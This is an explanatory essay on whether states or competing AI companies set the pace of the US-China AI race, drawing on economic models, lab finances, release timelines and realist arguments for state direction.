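# Who drives the AI race between states: governments or competing companies

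## What it means to drive an AI race

The "AI race" usually refers to the competition to build ever more capable artificial intelligence, mainly between the United States and China. Politicians mostly describe it as a race between nations. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach human-level AI. In July 2025 the Trump administration included "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites both as examples of officials describing AI development as a race. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that American lawmakers were still describing it this way at a congressional hearing in June 2026.

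Private companies, however, build the leading models. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal calls Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the largest sources of AI innovation, and contrasts AI with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where public money drove the discoveries. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House attributed America's lead in AI to "the enormous talent and innovation of our AI industry" and to the government's refusal to over-regulate. It is therefore not obvious whether governments or companies set the pace, or whether each pushes the other.

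A frontier lab is a company, or a unit of one, that builds frontier AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, so a lab can lose the label if its models don't keep up. The main American frontier labs are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five signed a White House safety accord in September 2026, along with the chip designer Nvidia, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The best-known Chinese labs are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models).

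Compute is the processing power that labs use to train and run models, and it comes from specialised chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also includes the data centres and electricity behind the chips in its definition. According to the paper, training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), prescribed no definition of AGI or "race" for its contributors. Most contributors had in mind a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above the human level, with some autonomy.

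Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. Segal treats it as hypothetical but says it could arrive within three to five years if models go on improving predictably with size, data and compute, as many lab leaders expect. The US government now uses the word more broadly. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, which would include a film-recommendation service. An American official who promises to lead in Super Intelligence may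 therefore mean only that the country should lead in AI.

### Two contests under one name

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper of 2 June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) separates two races that most commentary merges, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He describes both as "barely controlled". The companies compete for the best model and for the customers, investors and engineers that come with it, while the states compete for military and economic power. Ferguson names OpenAI as Anthropic's principal rival, and that rivalry could continue without a foreign competitor.

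The race between states is easy to confuse with the race between companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts (2026), has a single risk category for "AI developers or state-like actors" who race for strategic or economic advantage. Counting models by country also blurs the distinction. Segal counts forty notable American models in 2024, against fifteen Chinese and three European ones, but the American total combines the models of firms that were competing with each other. The race narrative, the claim in politics and lobbying that one's country must beat a rival to advanced AI, adds to the confusion. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI has argued against some copyright rules on the ground that they would hurt America's chances against China. Avoiding those rules would also help OpenAI compete with other companies.

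How separate the race between companies is from the race between states depends on the disputed idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If one is possible, the first lab to reach superintelligence may settle the contest between states as well as its own, so governments have good reason to care which lab that is and where it is. The writer Dan Wang doubts that such a lead is possible. In a letter quoted at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he argues that Chinese labs trail American ones, but not by years, and would probably follow closely even if an American lab reached superintelligence first. On his view, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal to a company but little to a country.

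Some writers deny that states are racing for AGI at all. *Against racing to AGI* holds that no such race is yet under way, despite the rhetoric. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunter view, that the existing race to AGI is between mostly American companies and that the story of a race between the United States and China began as a fiction. Others think that states do compete, but over several things. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five American races with China, including races to bring AI into the economy and into national security agencies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes a similar point about Chinese developers, whom industry constraints and Beijing's priorities push towards other kinds of progress. The answer to "who drives the race?" may therefore differ between the race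 to build the best model and the race to put AI into factories. The rest of the argument mainly concerns the first.

### What a driver would have to do

"Driving" is as loose a word as "race". It covers at least five questions: who starts the work, who pays for it, who supplies the scarce inputs, who can stop a release, and who decides what the finished model is for. The answers can differ even for a single product, so it isn't enough to ask whether the company or the government is in charge. Anthropic decided to build Claude, for example, and private money paid for most of it. Nearly all of the world's most sophisticated chips come from factories in Taiwan, as Ferguson points out, and neither Anthropic nor the American government owns those factories. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in the winter of 2025–26 over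 using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Segal notes that the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were relying on Claude in operations in Iran.

Three terms keep these roles apart. To set the pace is to determine how fast AI capabilities advance, by starting, funding and timing the work. The economist Li Gan's model of competing labs gives a fairly exact idea of what this involves. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a lab divides its compute between serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safety, and writes the speed of progress as

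speed = φ × (x × K)^½

where K is the lab's total compute, x is the share of it that goes into research on stronger models, and φ measures how productive that research is, which rises as better models help with the work. The lab chooses x. K depends also on whoever makes, sells and powers the chips. In Gan's illustrative numbers a lab that puts half its compute into such research needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. If it cuts the share to a quarter, it needs 22.1 months, only about four more, because its stock of compute goes on doubling every six months in the meantime. The 18 months are an assumption that Gan borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures predict nothing. But they do show that a lab's own restraint may count for less than one would think,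 and that a government which controlled the supply of compute could have a large influence on the pace without giving a single order inside a lab.

A government steers companies when it shapes what they build without owning them, through funds, procurement, standards, permits or the allocation of compute. In Segal's description, China's Communist Party steers by setting long-term strategy and channelling private energy towards its goals. The White House attempted some steering in March 2026 when it asked Congress, in a passage that Ferguson quotes, to speed up federal permits so that AI developers could generate their own power. Steering can change the pace of the race, but each case needs evidence that it did.

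Gating means that a government delays, restricts or bars the release or use of a model that a company has already built. It is the most visible kind of state power over AI, but it is not the same as controlling the race.

Suppose a country has three labs, each of which finishes a new model every January and July. Parliament then passes a law requiring inspectors to examine each finished model for two months before the public may use it. The models now come out in March and September, but the engineers still start on the next model in January, with the help of the January model, and still finish a new one every six months. Although the state decides when the public gets a model and can reject one altogether, it has not slowed the advance of capabilities at all. That would change if two months of lost sales left the labs short of money for chips, or if the inspectors got a say over training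 as well as release.

The accord that the labs signed at the White House in September 2026 is weaker than this imaginary law, but the same reasoning applies to it. It commits the labs to four layers of safety controls and audits. Basu summarizes it as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, it does not slow the race because each lab gains as much from hurrying as before, but he acknowledges that the audits could still make development safer.

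### Timing, resources and the counterfactual

Three tests help to decide between the rival accounts. None of them is enough alone.

Timing can show that a government did not start something. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the Action Plan of July 2025 cannot have prompted the company's work. But timing is much weaker evidence that a government had no influence. A lab may move early because it expects a contract or fears a ban, and officials may act on a worry long before they announce it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces a journalists' account of private conversations with President Biden's senior officials. The officials talked in public about ethics and lost jobs but, on this account, weighed every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. If that is accurate, the dates of their public measures do not reliably show when the rivalry began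 to matter. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, describes how advances in Chinese AI put pressure on American companies and American policy at once. A government's reaction to a foreign lab can therefore look, from the dates alone, like a reaction to its own labs.

The resource test is based on whose money and chips the work uses. In the United States, private investment far exceeds federal spending on civilian AI research. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) calls AI unlike any other defence technology in this respect. A company that pays for its own work can at least start without asking permission. But the test misses powers that don't show up in a budget, such as the president's power under the Defense Production Act, which the same paper mentions, to make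 private companies put federal orders first. Paying a large share of the bill also doesn't give a company or government control if someone else can cut off something the work needs.

The hardest test is to ask what would continue if one side withdrew. If Beijing gave up on advanced AI tomorrow, would OpenAI slow down while Anthropic and Google carried on? If the American labs merged into one, would fear of China be enough to keep it hurrying? This test comes closest to what people mean by "driving", but nobody can run the experiment, and Gan's model shows that the result can also depend on which cause is removed first. His labs race for two main reasons. They compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan calculates how much of the extra risk of catastrophe from racing, compared with a common rule for all labs, would disappear without the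 contest. In the version where full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first eliminates 69 percent of the extra risk. The average over both orders of removal is 44 percent, which implies that removing the contest second eliminates only about 19 percent. The contest is the same in both calculations, but the two causes multiply each other, so removing either one first accounts for most of the reduction.

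Gan's model does not include governments, but its lesson still applies here. If rivalry between companies and rivalry between states amplify each other, removing either the state or the companies' rivalry might stop most of the race. The percentage assigned to either side will then depend on which one the analyst imagines removing first.

### Chronology

China's State Council issued its national AI development plan in July 2017. The American National Security Commission on AI published its final report in 2021, and the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* includes it among many entries. In October 2022 Washington imposed broad export controls that forbid sending advanced chips to China without a licence, and ChatGPT was released in November. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 (Groll and Vasquez, *White House executive order on AI seeks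 to address security risks*, 2023). In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model and President Trump signed an order reversing Biden's AI policies. Trump's Action Plan followed in July 2025 and the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, in November. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) mentions both. In 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for AI on 20 March, postponed an order on the voluntary review of new models on 21 May, and issued a weaker version on 2 June. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models on 12 June, and the companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

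## The case that competing companies set the pace

The view that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at some length, he points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. He made the argument again that year with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China.

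Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke base the argument on a difference in belief about AGI. The leading American labs take it seriously as a goal, some of their chief executives expect it within a few years, and the companies are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars to reach it. Most of the advisers who influence Beijing doubt that AGI is close, and China's leaders had not made it a national target. On this account, American companies use China as an argument for more power supply and lighter regulation. If Beijing announced that it had no interest in AGI, the labs would lose that argument but would still be competing with one another.

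However, the argument moves rather quickly from the Chinese state to Chinese companies, and a company can race without its government. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, have voiced similar ambitions, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article argues that these companies invest only a fraction of what Western labs do. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a small budget doesn't show that a company isn't trying to win. The safer claim is that the race is between companies, most of which are American.

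Other writers share Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading of China, but not all of them are independent of him. The Transformer article draws on research its author did with him. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. However, they cite his work on the race narrative, and two of them wrote *Against racing to AGI*. The labs agree with half of the argument. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic insists that democracies must stay ahead of China, and credits an "exceptionally innovative ecosystem of companies" with building the tools for that lead.

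### How one release leads to the next

If companies set the pace, their competition must make each of them go faster than it otherwise would. The usual explanation is a loop in which a lab releases a stronger or cheaper model, customers and investors move towards it, other labs hurry to match it, and the winners of each round spend their new money on compute for the next model.

Developers can switch labs quickly because they pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. These charges brought in most of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A software firm that prefers a rival's new model can often send its next request there, and Anthropic stops earning from that firm at once. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites usage data showing that the top model on Cursor,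 a code editor that offers models from different labs, changed nearly every month in 2025.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that its income is steadier than those monthly changes imply. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Both findings can be true if customers buy from several labs at once and use more AI every month. In that case, a lab that falls behind may lose much of its growth but keep most of its customers.

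Investors fund AI companies before the revenue exists. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an old Anthropic pitch to investors, in which the company predicted that whoever had the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. An investor who believed this had a reason to invest immediately. The prediction also gave every other lab's investors a reason to hurry, whether or not it was true.

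The money then goes into compute. Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays for comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. It also booked a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. A lab in no hurry could have waited for cheaper compute, although Anthropic may have needed some of the short-notice compute to serve its customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

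Li Gan's model of competing labs shows why this spending is hard to stop. A lab that doubles its compute and keeps the same share for research advances about 41 percent faster. If its rival doubles too, neither gains on the other, but both advance faster, and the first to stop buying compute will fall behind.

A strong model helps the lab that built it even before anyone buys it. Anthropic says AI writes more than 90 percent of the company's code (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). The company warned in its share prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. If models speed up the work on their successors, a lab with a weaker model loses sales and also does its research more slowly.

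None of these steps requires a foreign threat, and companies may race even when the prize is not worth having. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their efforts between speed and safety. In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway, presumably because a firm that held back would still face the danger from its rivals' AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward in the model. The result doesn't show which side of the threshold the real labs are on, but it shows that a race can continue even if none of the participants wants the outcome.

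### From o1 to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long speculated that giving a model more computation when it is used would unlock new abilities, but it was unclear whether the method would work at scale. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, but *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) explains that the release alone was enough to show that the method worked. Competitors could now put their staff and chips into it with confidence.

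DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, four months after o1. President Trump took office that day, so the new administration's policies cannot have prompted the release. Al Majalla, a London-based magazine, describes R1 in *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) as competitive with the leading American models at a fraction of their training cost. Arbel and Tokson think that o1 helped Chinese labs in particular. Much of the American lead had rested on chips, data and capital, but after o1 labs could also compete through better algorithms, where Chinese researchers were at less of a disadvantage.

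American companies then responded to DeepSeek. Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques, even though DeepSeek had built some smaller versions of R1 on Llama, Meta's own model. Ideas had passed between companies before. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI later used it to take the lead. Labs also learn from each other without permission through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

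This is good evidence that companies match one another quickly, but weaker evidence that o1 led DeepSeek to build R1. R1 came out four months after o1, and DeepSeek may have started work on it well before September 2024, since the idea was already in the literature. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1 and run it for free, so competition for paying customers does not obviously explain the release.

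If a rival can catch up in four months by copying, it is not obvious why a lab should pay so much to be first. Arbel and Tokson take fast copying as a reason not to race, and add that AI products have few network effects, the advantages that grow with a product's number of users and help an early leader keep its market. That is sensible advice for a country, but a company with sales of $17 billion a quarter may gain a great deal from having the best product for a few months. Because its lead won't last, it must soon try to win the next few months as well.

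### Autumn 2026

The releases of autumn 2026 show the same behaviour among American companies. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 1 September and OpenAI's response, GPT-6 Astra, to 3 September. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) reports that Google and Meta also released models within the same 72 hours. Le Recul found the two leading models tied at 53 points on the current version of an independent index. Many comparisons still quoted an outdated version, which had put Anthropic ahead by 66 to 61.

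Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Forlini calls it the company's answer to GPT-6 Astra, and it was 20 percent cheaper. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

| Date in 2026 | Company | Model | Price per million tokens read / written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 |
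| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 |

OpenAI also compared its new model with Anthropic's by name, reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) includes OpenAI's caveat that Fable's results excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

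OpenAI could not have built its model in the eight days after Anthropic released one, because training and testing a frontier model take far longer. A lab can change a price or a release date in eight days, but neither shows how fast capabilities advance. A better interval to examine is the ten weeks or so between each company's September and November models. In that time OpenAI raised its score on the same exam by 5.2 points and cut the cost of running it by more than two thirds. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims output up to 30 percent faster than in the previous version. Throughout those ten weeks, each company knew that the other had a model about as good as its own.

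Both companies released their next leading models within seven weeks of signing the White House safety accord of 29 September. Anthropic's planned share sale may have influenced the timing more than the accord did. The company had filed to list on the stock market, and its quarterly revenue growth had slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent. Forlini describes the November launch as critical to the company's effort to speed up growth again, and possibly its last big release before the listing.

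Price competition complicates the loop because it can take money away from research. Anthropic estimated that price reductions and discounts had cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, before the November cuts. After a 20 percent cut, a lab has to sell 25 percent more tokens to earn the same revenue. Unless the new model is cheaper to run, serving the extra tokens uses compute that could have gone into the next model. Competition therefore speeds up research when new business or investment grows faster than prices fall, as it had at Anthropic up to September, but may not otherwise.

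### Public and private money

Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion in federal spending on nondefense AI research and development in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, about 33 times as much. Anthropic's bill for short-notice compute in a single quarter of 2026 was $5.0 billion, more than the federal figure for the full year.

The ratio compares two rather different things. The "nondefense" figure leaves out the Pentagon, whose AI budget request for 2024 was $1.8 billion according to Transformer. Adding that request to Segal's figure brings the ratio down to about 21 to 1, although the request is for a different year and is not the same as money spent. The federal figure also leaves out secret programmes, tax relief and what agencies pay for finished AI products. Private investment covers more than research, including money for sales staff and for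 companies that build applications on other firms' models. Such totals also usually count what companies raise from investors, and so miss what Google or Meta spends out of its own profits. That omission is large, since Brookings puts American technology companies' spending on new data centres in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Al Majalla puts American private investment in AI at nearly $300 billion in 2025 and directly obligated federal AI contracts at more than $7 billion in 2026, but gives no source for either figure. The ratio is about 43 to 1, but this does not show a rise from the earlier 33 to 1, because contracts are not research grants and the two figures again come from different years. Still, the errors would have to be enormous for federal contracts to exceed private investment. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible, in February 2026, that private spending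 on advanced AI exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country.

The companies have a much stronger claim to setting the pace if the test is whose resources the work uses. Ferguson says that neither race is meaningfully regulated, so the only constraints are financial and physical. If he is right, the companies control most of the financial constraint, but it is less clear that they control the physical one, which includes chips and electricity.

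### Companies as sovereign powers

Some writers think technology companies now have a kind of power that used to belong to states. Segal cites the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that these companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, beyond the reach of regulators. Segal thinks their power is becoming comparable to that of countries in some respects. The companies could set technical and safety standards that limit what governments can do later. They could also cut a weaker state off from data, compute or models during a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Because the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, a sudden advance may catch a government unprepared.

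Only the last of these points has much to do with pace. An official who doesn't know how far a lab has got can hardly decide when the lab should take the next step. The others concern who makes the rules, and a company could greatly influence a small country's rules without speeding up AI.

"Sovereignty" also seems too strong a word for the companies' position at home. In the ordinary sense, a sovereign is one that no higher authority can overrule, but the Commerce Department overruled Anthropic in June 2026 when it made the company withdraw two models. Bremmer's description fits a large American company's relation to a weak foreign state better than its relation to Washington.

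The claim that companies are sovereign is also in tension with the claim that competition drives them. Anthropic's directors could decide to spend a year on safety research and release nothing new, but OpenAI and Google would go on releasing models, and Anthropic would lose much of the growth it needs to pay for $895.4 billion of commitments. A company in that position has less choice about its speed than a sovereign would. If competing companies together set the pace, it may be faster than any of them would choose alone.

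### How private is the private money?

Governments help pay for AI in ways that don't show up in a comparison of research budgets. The amount of public money matters less to the question of who sets the pace than whether the models would have come earlier or later without it.

Public education and research precede the companies' work. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. American labs therefore depend partly on skills that other countries, including China, paid to develop. This probably affects how fast the whole field can move, but it can't explain why two American companies released new models ten weeks after their last ones, because both had access to the same pool of researchers throughout.

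Foreign governments also own parts of the labs. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, bought into OpenAI in 2024. The Qatar Investment Authority and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, invested in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. This money is hard to describe as private, and some of these investors want more than a financial return. Al Majalla reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which plan to put more than £100 billion into AI, made access to American chips a key part of their talks with President Trump.

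These stakes may have brought some models forward if the labs had already gone to every other investor, but not if private investors were ready to buy the same shares. By September 2026 Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so no single fund could have slowed it much by declining to invest. A state investor probably mattered more in earlier years, when the labs had little revenue, though even then buying a minority stake was not the same as deciding what a lab built or when.

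According to Transformer, citing *The New Yorker*, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in federal funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI took $30 million from Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, and later raised $13 billion from Microsoft. The episode suggests that a lab will take government money if it can, but also that OpenAI could advance without the federal billions it had asked for.

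Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a more recent test of how much federal business matters. In early 2026 the Pentagon took the severe step of declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's revenue still rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. By the end of September, around 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million with it over the previous year. This is only one company, in a boom, and nobody knows how much it would have earned on better terms with the Pentagon. But it is hard to believe that military contracts kept Anthropic in the race.

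Electricity and permits are a more serious difficulty for the view that companies set the pace. A lab can replace one investor or customer with another, but it can't run a data centre that lacks permission to connect to a power supply. Anthropic plans to replace its expensive short-term compute with cheaper capacity in its own infrastructure as that comes into service, and public authorities can affect how soon this happens. Gan's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much a delay would slow a lab. If a lab had 20 percent less compute than planned and gave the same share of it to research, it would advance about 11 percent more slowly. Fast-tracking AI infrastructure, as the Trump administration promised in its AI Action Plan, could therefore bring later models forward.

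The US government can speed up or slow down all the American labs through data centre permits, but this doesn't give it the same role as the companies. A company still has to want the data centre, find the money and decide how much of the compute to use for research, and the labs would continue to compete at the new speed. Permits also take effect slowly. One granted this year may affect the models of 2028, but it doesn't help to explain a release next month.

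Companies may be spending their own money because they expect the state to help them later, though this is the hardest possibility to test. A board might approve a huge data centre because it believes the government will relax the rules, buy the product or rescue the company if demand disappoints. Some investors do seem to bet on politics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for a trillion-dollar expansion of compute and energy to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion, which is only about half of one percent of Al Majalla's figure for a year of American private investment. Larger companies may have similar expectations, but their accounts would not show it, because spending is recorded the same way whether a company expects favours or sales.

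Arbel and Tokson think that without a national policy of racing China, normal competitive pressure would continue and development would not stall, but labs would take more care to test their systems and add safeguards, if only to avoid liability. They offer this as a judgement and do not estimate how long the extra care would delay releases. If they are right, commercial rivalry is enough to keep the race going, but national policy still has some effect on how soon new models reach the public, because extra testing takes time.

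## The case that states direct the race

States could direct the race even if companies build and pay for the leading models. The best foundation for this view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI, which sells training data to AI labs. They start from what scholars of international relations call realism, the idea that each state has to look after its own strength because no authority stands above states to protect them and they can't count on help from others. Because strength is relative, a technology that makes a rival much stronger is a threat even to a country that also gains from it. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that states can end up competing like this without wanting to dominate anyone.

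AI could change the balance of power between states both economically and militarily. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's economic power may come to depend on how many advanced chips it has to run them. AI could also produce new weapons. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure would let its owner subdue other states without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A system that could find every missile submarine would undermine that deterrence and might leave one state in complete control. Superintelligence would matter more than any single weapon because it would speed up the invention of all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses could stop states from competing for these advantages, because militaries want hacking and autonomous operation, the abilities most likely to trigger a pause.

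*Against racing to AGI* opposes racing but sets out the argument for it as a game between two states. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, because 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the ranking depends on four assumptions that the paper spells out: AGI is achievable soon, it gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is racing or likely to.

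Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the military advantage for the sake of argument but rank the outcomes differently. If superintelligence could make one state dominant, its rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The state that built it might also lose control of something stronger than its own army. Racing alone would then be worse than holding back together, and a state would race only if it expected its rival to, so the decision would depend on what each government believes about the other.

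Even if the realist argument is right, it only explains why governments want their countries to be ahead, not whether they determine how fast anyone gets there. A president who thinks American labs are leading and already working as fast as they can might protect the country's relative power by leaving them alone. Showing that states direct the race requires evidence that governments started, funded or timed work that companies would not have done anyway.

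### The Manhattan Project and its AI versions

Evidence of state direction is easy to find for nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the internet. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4 percent of American GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, traces semiconductors, GPS and the internet to Cold War military contracts. No company would have put a man on the Moon in 1969 for profit. AI has attracted money on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but from private investors. Segal puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion, which is close to 0.4 percent of today's GDP, or about $120 billion.

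In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress 32 recommendations, the first of which was an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. As MeriTalk reported it, the plan looks more like procurement than the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Pentagon would give the project a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to put federal orders first. On the day the report came out, The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers AI and geopolitics, complained that the commission had called for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

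Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more dramatic project, a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. They think it would be a mistake, because China could watch the site by satellite and would be more likely to sabotage or attack it than to wait for American domination. They would rather see states deter one another from bids for domination by threatening sabotage, keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and strengthen their own chip industries. So the paper with the best argument for state competition opposes a state project. It also describes several "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way, funded by corporations.

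Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, expected the government to step in regardless of what anyone recommended. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he reasoned that Washington would never let a start-up control a technology that could decide wars, because a start-up could not keep Chinese spies from stealing its models and its chief executive should not command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He expected alarming AI demonstrations, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, to persuade officials eventually. The labs would not have to become state property. Aschenbrenner thought they might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies.

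Aschenbrenner calls this claim "descriptive", but it is a prediction, because it concerns events that had not yet happened. He also recommends the project as the only sane option. The commission's proposal is harder to check than his forecasts because it is purely a recommendation. Events up to late 2026 can't prove it wrong, but they can show whether anyone followed it, and so far Congress has not.

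| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington debates an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Partly right: the commission proposed one in 2024, and officials have borrowed the name for other work |
| A government AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet |
| The leading labs merge "voluntarily" | By 2028 | No: they signed a joint safety accord but still compete on price and performance |
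| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | By 2028 | No |
| Democracies form a coalition to build AGI | By 2028 | No: Washington has preferred deals with individual countries |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | By 2028 | No sign of it |

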